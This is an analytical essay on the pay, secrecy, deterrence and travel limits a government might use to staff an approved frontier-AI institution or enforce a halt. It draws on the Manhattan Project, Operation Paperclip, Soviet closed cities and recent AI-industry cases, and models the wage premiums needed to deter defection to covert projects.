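J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the project's weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, thought his salary of $10,000 a year was too high. In September 1943 he wrote to the president of the University of California, which employed him, that it was a little over $200 a month more than the usual formula would give him. He suggested a cut because he did not think war work should raise anyone's income much. The university's financial officer saw no particular reason for one. Both letters appear in a 1983 collection from Los Alamos National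 Laboratory. The salary would be worth about $190,000 today, slightly less than the current General Schedule ceiling.

Los Alamos set other scientists' pay in two ways. Some kept their old pay on a "no loss, no gain" basis, except that academics on ten-month salaries received the same monthly rate for twelve months, so a professor who had earned $5,000 would get $6,000. It paid others on a scale based on degrees and experience, from $200 a month for a new graduate to $280 for a new PhD, with a maximum of $400 a month (about $90,000 a year in today's money).

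The system caused resentment because scientists from industry earned more than those from universities, and technicians hired at market rates often earned more than the young scientists above them. The laboratory submitted a salary plan in June 1943 but did not get it approved until February 1944, and it had no promotion system before then.

Few of the staff at Los Alamos could have found much better pay elsewhere. From October 1942 the federal government controlled wages across the economy, so a rival employer could not simply offer a physicist five times as much. Young men also faced the draft. The average technical employee was under 30, and the laboratory worked hard to have its staff excused from military service. When the War Department stopped excusing men under 22 in February 1944, the Army drafted the youngest scientists and sent them back to the laboratory as soldiers. A private's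 basic pay was $50 a month, a quarter of what a new graduate earned there as a civilian.

The Manhattan Project is weak evidence that patriotism can replace 94% of someone's pay, because hardly anyone had to give up that much. A government could copy the wartime wage controls in a crisis, but companies would look for ways around them. During the war, employers competed for workers by offering health insurance, which the controls largely exempted. AI companies would probably offer more shares or compute.

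Fear of Germany motivated people. In September 1942 the physicist Leo Szilard warned his colleagues in Chicago of disaster if the Germans got the bomb first. Isidor Rabi declined to move to Los Alamos but offered half his time unpaid. Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944, after learning that Germany had no serious bomb programme, but almost everyone else stayed. Oppenheimer gave one reason in a postwar speech, calling the work "an organic necessity" that a scientist could not stop. An approved institution that enforced a halt could appeal to researchers' fear of AI, but it would have to suppress that kind of curiosity.

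Scientists bargained harder over working conditions than over money. A Los Alamos anniversary article, *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost*, describes how Oppenheimer had to recruit people without telling them what the work was, where it was or how long it would last. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, also wanted them in uniform. Rabi and Robert Bacher, both from a radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought military command was bad for research. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Groves then signed a letter promising that the laboratory would stay civilian through 1943, and Bacher joined but said he would resign the moment the Army took over. The Army never did, and the concession secured one of the laboratory's most important leaders at no financial cost to the government.

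### German engineers under contract

The German rocket engineers who came to America under Project Overcast, later part of Operation Paperclip, had less bargaining power because Germany was in ruins and the main alternative for many was to work for the Soviet Union. *Operation Paperclip at Fort Bliss* (Enscore, 1998) reports that 118 of them had reached the Texas army post by February 1946. The Army first gave them six-month contracts, extended these by another six months, and then offered five-year contracts.

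At first the engineers lived and worked on six acres. They went shopping in groups of four with a sergeant, and had no access to technical journals or American experts. Their families stayed in Germany, where the Army had promised to feed and house them, until the Army began bringing them over in December 1946. Under the US War Department's *Contract for Employment of Foreign Nationals with the War Department* (1946), the engineer William August Schulze had to accept any security measures the president ordered before he could enter the country or start work. The commander at Fort Bliss knew that some of the men slipped through a hole in the fence at night to walk in the desert. Enscore says the commander allowed this to relieve tension.

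Even these men found ways to strengthen their bargaining position. Herbert Axster, one of the group, later admitted that they had withheld information from their interrogators to make sure the Americans would take them. They also hoped to find a richer sponsor than the Army once they arrived, perhaps General Electric.

Paperclip resembles an approved institution more closely than its rocket work suggests, because the United States also hired specialists to keep them away from the Soviet Union. *Physicists as reparations?* (Hagmann, 2023) explains that officials called this aim "denial" and that it became dominant as the Cold War began. Paperclip and related programmes brought 642 specialists to the United States by the end of 1952. The Soviet Union occupied the area around Vienna, and one American list named Austrians whose return to Austria was to be prevented at all costs. The list included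 the physicists Lise Meitner, Erwin Schrödinger and Wolfgang Pauli, none of whom built rockets.

Denial did not always require a government salary. When most government laboratories showed no interest in Editha Karl-Kroupa, an expert on radioactive elements, officials wrote to more than 20 companies on her behalf. After over six months of waiting, she joined the chemical company Monsanto, which then paid her salary.

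Private companies also hired people away from the programme. Kurt Lehovec, a semiconductor physicist, left an Army laboratory in 1952 because industry paid much more, and later patented an important part of the integrated circuit. He still worked in America, so his departure did not defeat the programme's purpose. Officials did not always try to compete on pay. In 1959 a 30-year-old physicist wanted more than $1,000 a month. An Army general said the programme might consider him if he dropped the demand, but he went to a university instead.

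The Soviet Union took more than 2,000 German specialists by force in October 1946. It paid many of them well but kept the rocket engineers away from its most secret work. It let most of the specialists go home once their knowledge was out of date, but outdated knowledge of AI might still be dangerous.

### Closed cities and a rehired scientist

The Soviet Union kept its weapons scientists in towns that did not appear on public maps. Residents of Arzamas-16 and similar towns lived behind guarded fences and needed permission to leave or to receive visitors. In return they had higher pay, better housing and shops with food that was hard to find elsewhere. The historian Kate Brown describes in *Plutopia* (2013) how people in the plutonium town of Ozersk came to value these privileges so highly that many wanted to keep the fence after the Soviet Union collapsed.

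Such privileges were valuable because Soviet citizens could not buy them. An AI researcher with $40 million can already buy a good house in a safe town, so a government could offer little to make up for limits on leaving.

Fear was also part of the Soviet nuclear project. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) retells a story, possibly untrue, that after the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, officials gave the highest awards to the people they would have shot if the bomb had failed.

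The limits also continued after the job ended. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, lost his access to secret work in 1968. In 1975 the government still refused to let him collect his Nobel Peace Prize in Oslo because it said he knew state secrets.

South Africa tried a milder approach with Wouter Basson, the doctor who had run the apartheid government's chemical and biological weapons programme. He left the army in the early 1990s and made several trips to Libya, which worried the American and British governments. In 1995 Nelson Mandela's government put him back on the military payroll as a doctor. Evidence given to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission suggests it did so to keep him under control.

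This cost about as much as employing one military doctor, but it did not give the government full control. Police arrested Basson in 1997 on suspicion of selling ecstasy, then found trunks of documents from the weapons programme that he was not supposed to have kept. A court acquitted him of all charges in 2002. If an AI researcher kept a copy of a model or its training code, employing the researcher in an approved institution would not make that copy secure.

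### Attitudes to defence work

A national security mission would put off some AI researchers. In 2020, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published a survey of about 160 American AI professionals. More than three-quarters felt positive or neutral about working on projects funded by the Defense Department, and they were keener on humanitarian uses than on battlefield ones. Many were attracted by interesting problems and unusual resources, while a common reason for refusing was fear of doing harm. The sample was small, and people who say in a survey that they would work on a project may not leave a company to do it.

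Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers in 2019 and found overwhelming opposition to work on lethal autonomous weapons, but much less to work on military logistics. The respondents also had little trust in national militaries. These answers suggest that an approved institution would recruit more easily if a civilian body ran it and its work did not include weapons.

More recent evidence comes mostly from protests, which attract people with strong opinions. In 2024 about 200 Google DeepMind employees, around 5% of its staff, signed a letter against military contracts. In early 2026 hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI publicly supported Anthropic when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A few people resigned, but most stayed at companies that sell AI to the military. They may not object to the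 work, or the pay may make up for it.

Suppose a quarter of 500 researchers object to defence work, and each wants another $1 million a year to join an institution with military ties. The extra pay would cost $125 million a year. A civilian director and a written limit on military work could attract them for much less, if they believed the government would keep to the limit.

### Why secrecy costs money

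Secrecy makes a job worse because researchers who cannot publish lose recognition, and those who cannot travel miss conferences and time with family. For researchers whose parents live abroad, a travel ban could be worse than a large pay cut.

The biologists in Stern's study accepted 25% less from firms that let them publish. If AI researchers made the same trade-off, someone who would take $2.5 million a year with the right to publish would want about $3.3 million without it. For 500 people, the difference would be more than $400 million a year, and limits on travel would add to that.

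Secrecy has the opposite effect on people who have already joined. After five years without a public paper, a researcher has little to show another employer and may receive worse offers. The institution can then keep that person for less pay. But candidates can see this coming and may ask for more money at the start or refuse to join.

A government that hires researchers gains some legal control over what they publish, because it can impose stricter secrecy on its employees than on private citizens. In 1980 the US Supreme Court let the government take the profits from a book by Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, who had published it without the review he had agreed to when he was hired. A law that stopped private researchers from publishing would be much harder to defend in an American court.

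### Pay as a deterrent

An *efficiency wage* is pay above a worker's outside option, so that losing the job is itself a penalty. Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz used the idea in 1984 to explain why firms might pay more than they need to fill a post. For an AI researcher tempted to join an illegal project, staying honest pays at least as well as defecting if

p × (w/r + F) ≥ G

Here G is the gain from defecting, p is the chance of detection, w is the yearly premium over the best legal alternative, and r is the yearly rate at which the researcher discounts future money. A premium that continues indefinitely is worth w/r today. F is the money value of any further penalty, such as prison. A researcher who defects gets G for certain but has a chance p of losing the premium and incurring F.

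Suppose a covert backer offers a researcher $100 million, the chance of detection is 50%, the discount rate is 10% and the only penalty is losing the job. The researcher's future pay premium then has to be worth $200 million today, or $20 million a year, for a 50% chance of losing it to cancel out the offer. Paying that premium to 500 researchers would cost $10 billion a year, on top of the $1.25 billion needed to match finance salaries after a halt.

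| Chance of detection | Other penalty | Premium per person per year | Cost per year for 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | $50 million | $25 billion |
| 50% | None | $20 million | $10 billion |
| 50% | Worth $100 million | $10 million | $5 billion |
| 80% | None | $12.5 million | $6.25 billion |
| 80% | Worth $100 million | $2.5 million | $1.25 billion |

Raising the chance of detection from 50% to 80% saves $3.75 billion a year, even without other penalties. A government could spend up to $7.5 million a year monitoring each researcher before the cost exceeded the savings.

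Doubling a prison sentence less than doubles its deterrent value, because people discount the later years. Suppose a researcher would pay $10 million to avoid each year in prison. At a 10% discount rate, a ten-year sentence equals a fine of about $61 million, and a twenty-year sentence equals one of about $85 million. With a 50% chance of detection, doubling the sentence from ten years to twenty lowers the premium from $13.9 million to $11.5 million. Keeping the ten-year sentence but raising the chance of detection to 60% lowers the premium from $13.9 million to $10.5 million.

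Confiscating the payment would also lower the premium. If the government could take back the whole $100 million from anyone it caught, the premium in the 50% case without other penalties would fall from $20 million to $10 million. But a backer might make the money harder to recover by paying in cryptocurrency or in a country that refuses to cooperate.

The premium works badly if researchers do not expect the job to last. If they see a 30% chance each year that it will end for other reasons, such as a new government or automation, they discount the premium at roughly 40%. The government would then have to pay $80 million a year in the 50% case. It could instead withhold part of researchers' pay, which they would forfeit if they defected. A researcher who had $4 million a year withheld would have $20 million to lose after five years, ignoring interest. This would be cheaper than a premium,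 though researchers would want some extra pay for waiting.

The condition also treats G as a sum of money. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied more than a thousand confidential files about the company's AI systems while secretly working with Chinese companies. Prosecutors said one of those companies had offered him a salary of about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. He also founded his own company, so the salary was probably not his main motive. Google took more than a year to discover the theft. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Someone who wants to run a company, help a country or see what a larger model can do may defect for much less than $100 million in cash, and a higher salary may not dissuade them.

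The MIRI draft agreement leaves the size of penalties to each state. Scher and colleagues also suggest relying on whistleblowers. If a covert project needs five people, and each has an independent 20% chance of reporting it, there is a 67% chance that at least one will. A $20 million reward might raise that chance. The government would pay it only when somebody exposed a project, but would have to guard against invented accusations.

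### Limits on changing jobs

Employers already use contracts to make leaving harder. A *non-compete clause* bars an employee from joining a rival for some time after leaving. With paid notice, often called garden leave, the employer keeps paying the employee during that period. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind used non-competes of up to a year for some staff in Britain and paid them while they waited.

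A noncompete clause is much harsher without pay. Suppose a researcher earns $10 million a year and a rival offers $12 million. If they must wait a year unpaid, they lose $10 million, which the extra $2 million a year would take five years to recover. On full pay they lose no salary, but their knowledge becomes less useful to the rival while they wait. At Meta's departure rate of 19% a year, 95 of 500 such researchers would leave annually, and paying each of them for a year would cost $950 million.

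Hawaii banned noncompete clauses for technology workers in 2015, and Natarajan Balasubramanian and colleagues found that pay for new hires then rose by about 4% and job changes by 11%. Those workers were not elite researchers, but a 4% saving on $10 million in pay would be only $400,000.

California, where most American frontier AI companies are based, makes almost all non-competes void, and since 2024 its law has also covered clauses signed in other states. Congress could override this for people with dangerous AI skills, or a federal licence could require companies to use paid notice periods. Either way, a notice period only delays a move, so it suits a company whose secrets are outdated within a year better than a government worried about a skill that lasts for decades.

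Export rules can restrict people for longer. American law treats telling a foreigner about controlled technology as an export to that person's country, even if the conversation takes place in the United States. Published research is generally exempt. In October 2022 the United States also required its citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping to make advanced chips at certain Chinese factories. Some American engineers in China had to stop work within days. Criminal violations of export law carry up to 20 years in prison.

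A similar rule could forbid Americans from helping to train frontier models abroad. It would cost almost nothing in salaries and, under a partial ban, would remove the best foreign offers. But it usually wouldn't apply to foreign researchers who went home, and it usually couldn't be enforced against Americans who moved to countries that refused to extradite them.

### Limits on leaving the country

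China has reportedly gone further by limiting travel for some people in its AI industry. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, and The Information reported that some employees of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, had to hand in their passports. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had stopped two co-founders of the AI startup Manus from leaving while it reviewed the company's sale to Meta. Manus had already moved to Singapore, so Chinese founders abroad may now be reluctant to visit China.

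Democracies can restrict travel too, but within narrower limits. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the State Department could not refuse people passports for their political beliefs without authority from Congress. In 1981 it allowed the government to revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing American agents abroad. Neither case settles whether the government could confine, because of what they know, 500 people who have done nothing wrong.

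If only one country banned frontier work, keeping 500 researchers there could cost $4 billion a year. Stopping them from leaving could cut that to $1.25 billion, enough to match finance salaries. The $2.75 billion saved would come from the researchers, who would each lose $5.5 million a year and the freedom to leave.

Many AI researchers would leave before an exit ban took effect. When Michigan began to enforce non-competes in 1985, inventors became more likely to move to states that did not enforce them, and Matt Marx, Jasjit Singh and Lee Fleming found that the effect was stronger for inventors whose work had more influence. A debate in Congress would give AI researchers months of warning. If 50 of the 500 emigrated before the ban, a foreign laboratory could hire a very strong team, and the government would save money only on those who were least likely to leave.

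Fewer people would enter the field as well. This would help a government that wanted a permanent halt, because it would have fewer newcomers to watch. But it would hurt a government that ran its own frontier project, especially if it relied on immigrants, who could choose a country that let them leave. The Soviet Union and China could restrict people who had grown up there and had few other places to go, but most noncitizens who earn AI doctorates in America have another country to return to.

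A government could instead pay researchers to accept restrictions voluntarily. It might offer $1 million a year to each researcher who agrees to ask permission before travelling, report every new job and accept home inspections. If 400 of the 500 signed, the scheme would cost $400 million a year, much less than outbidding foreign laboratories for all 500. The other 100 might be planning to emigrate or might have parents in another country, and the government would have to find out which before deciding how closely to watch them.
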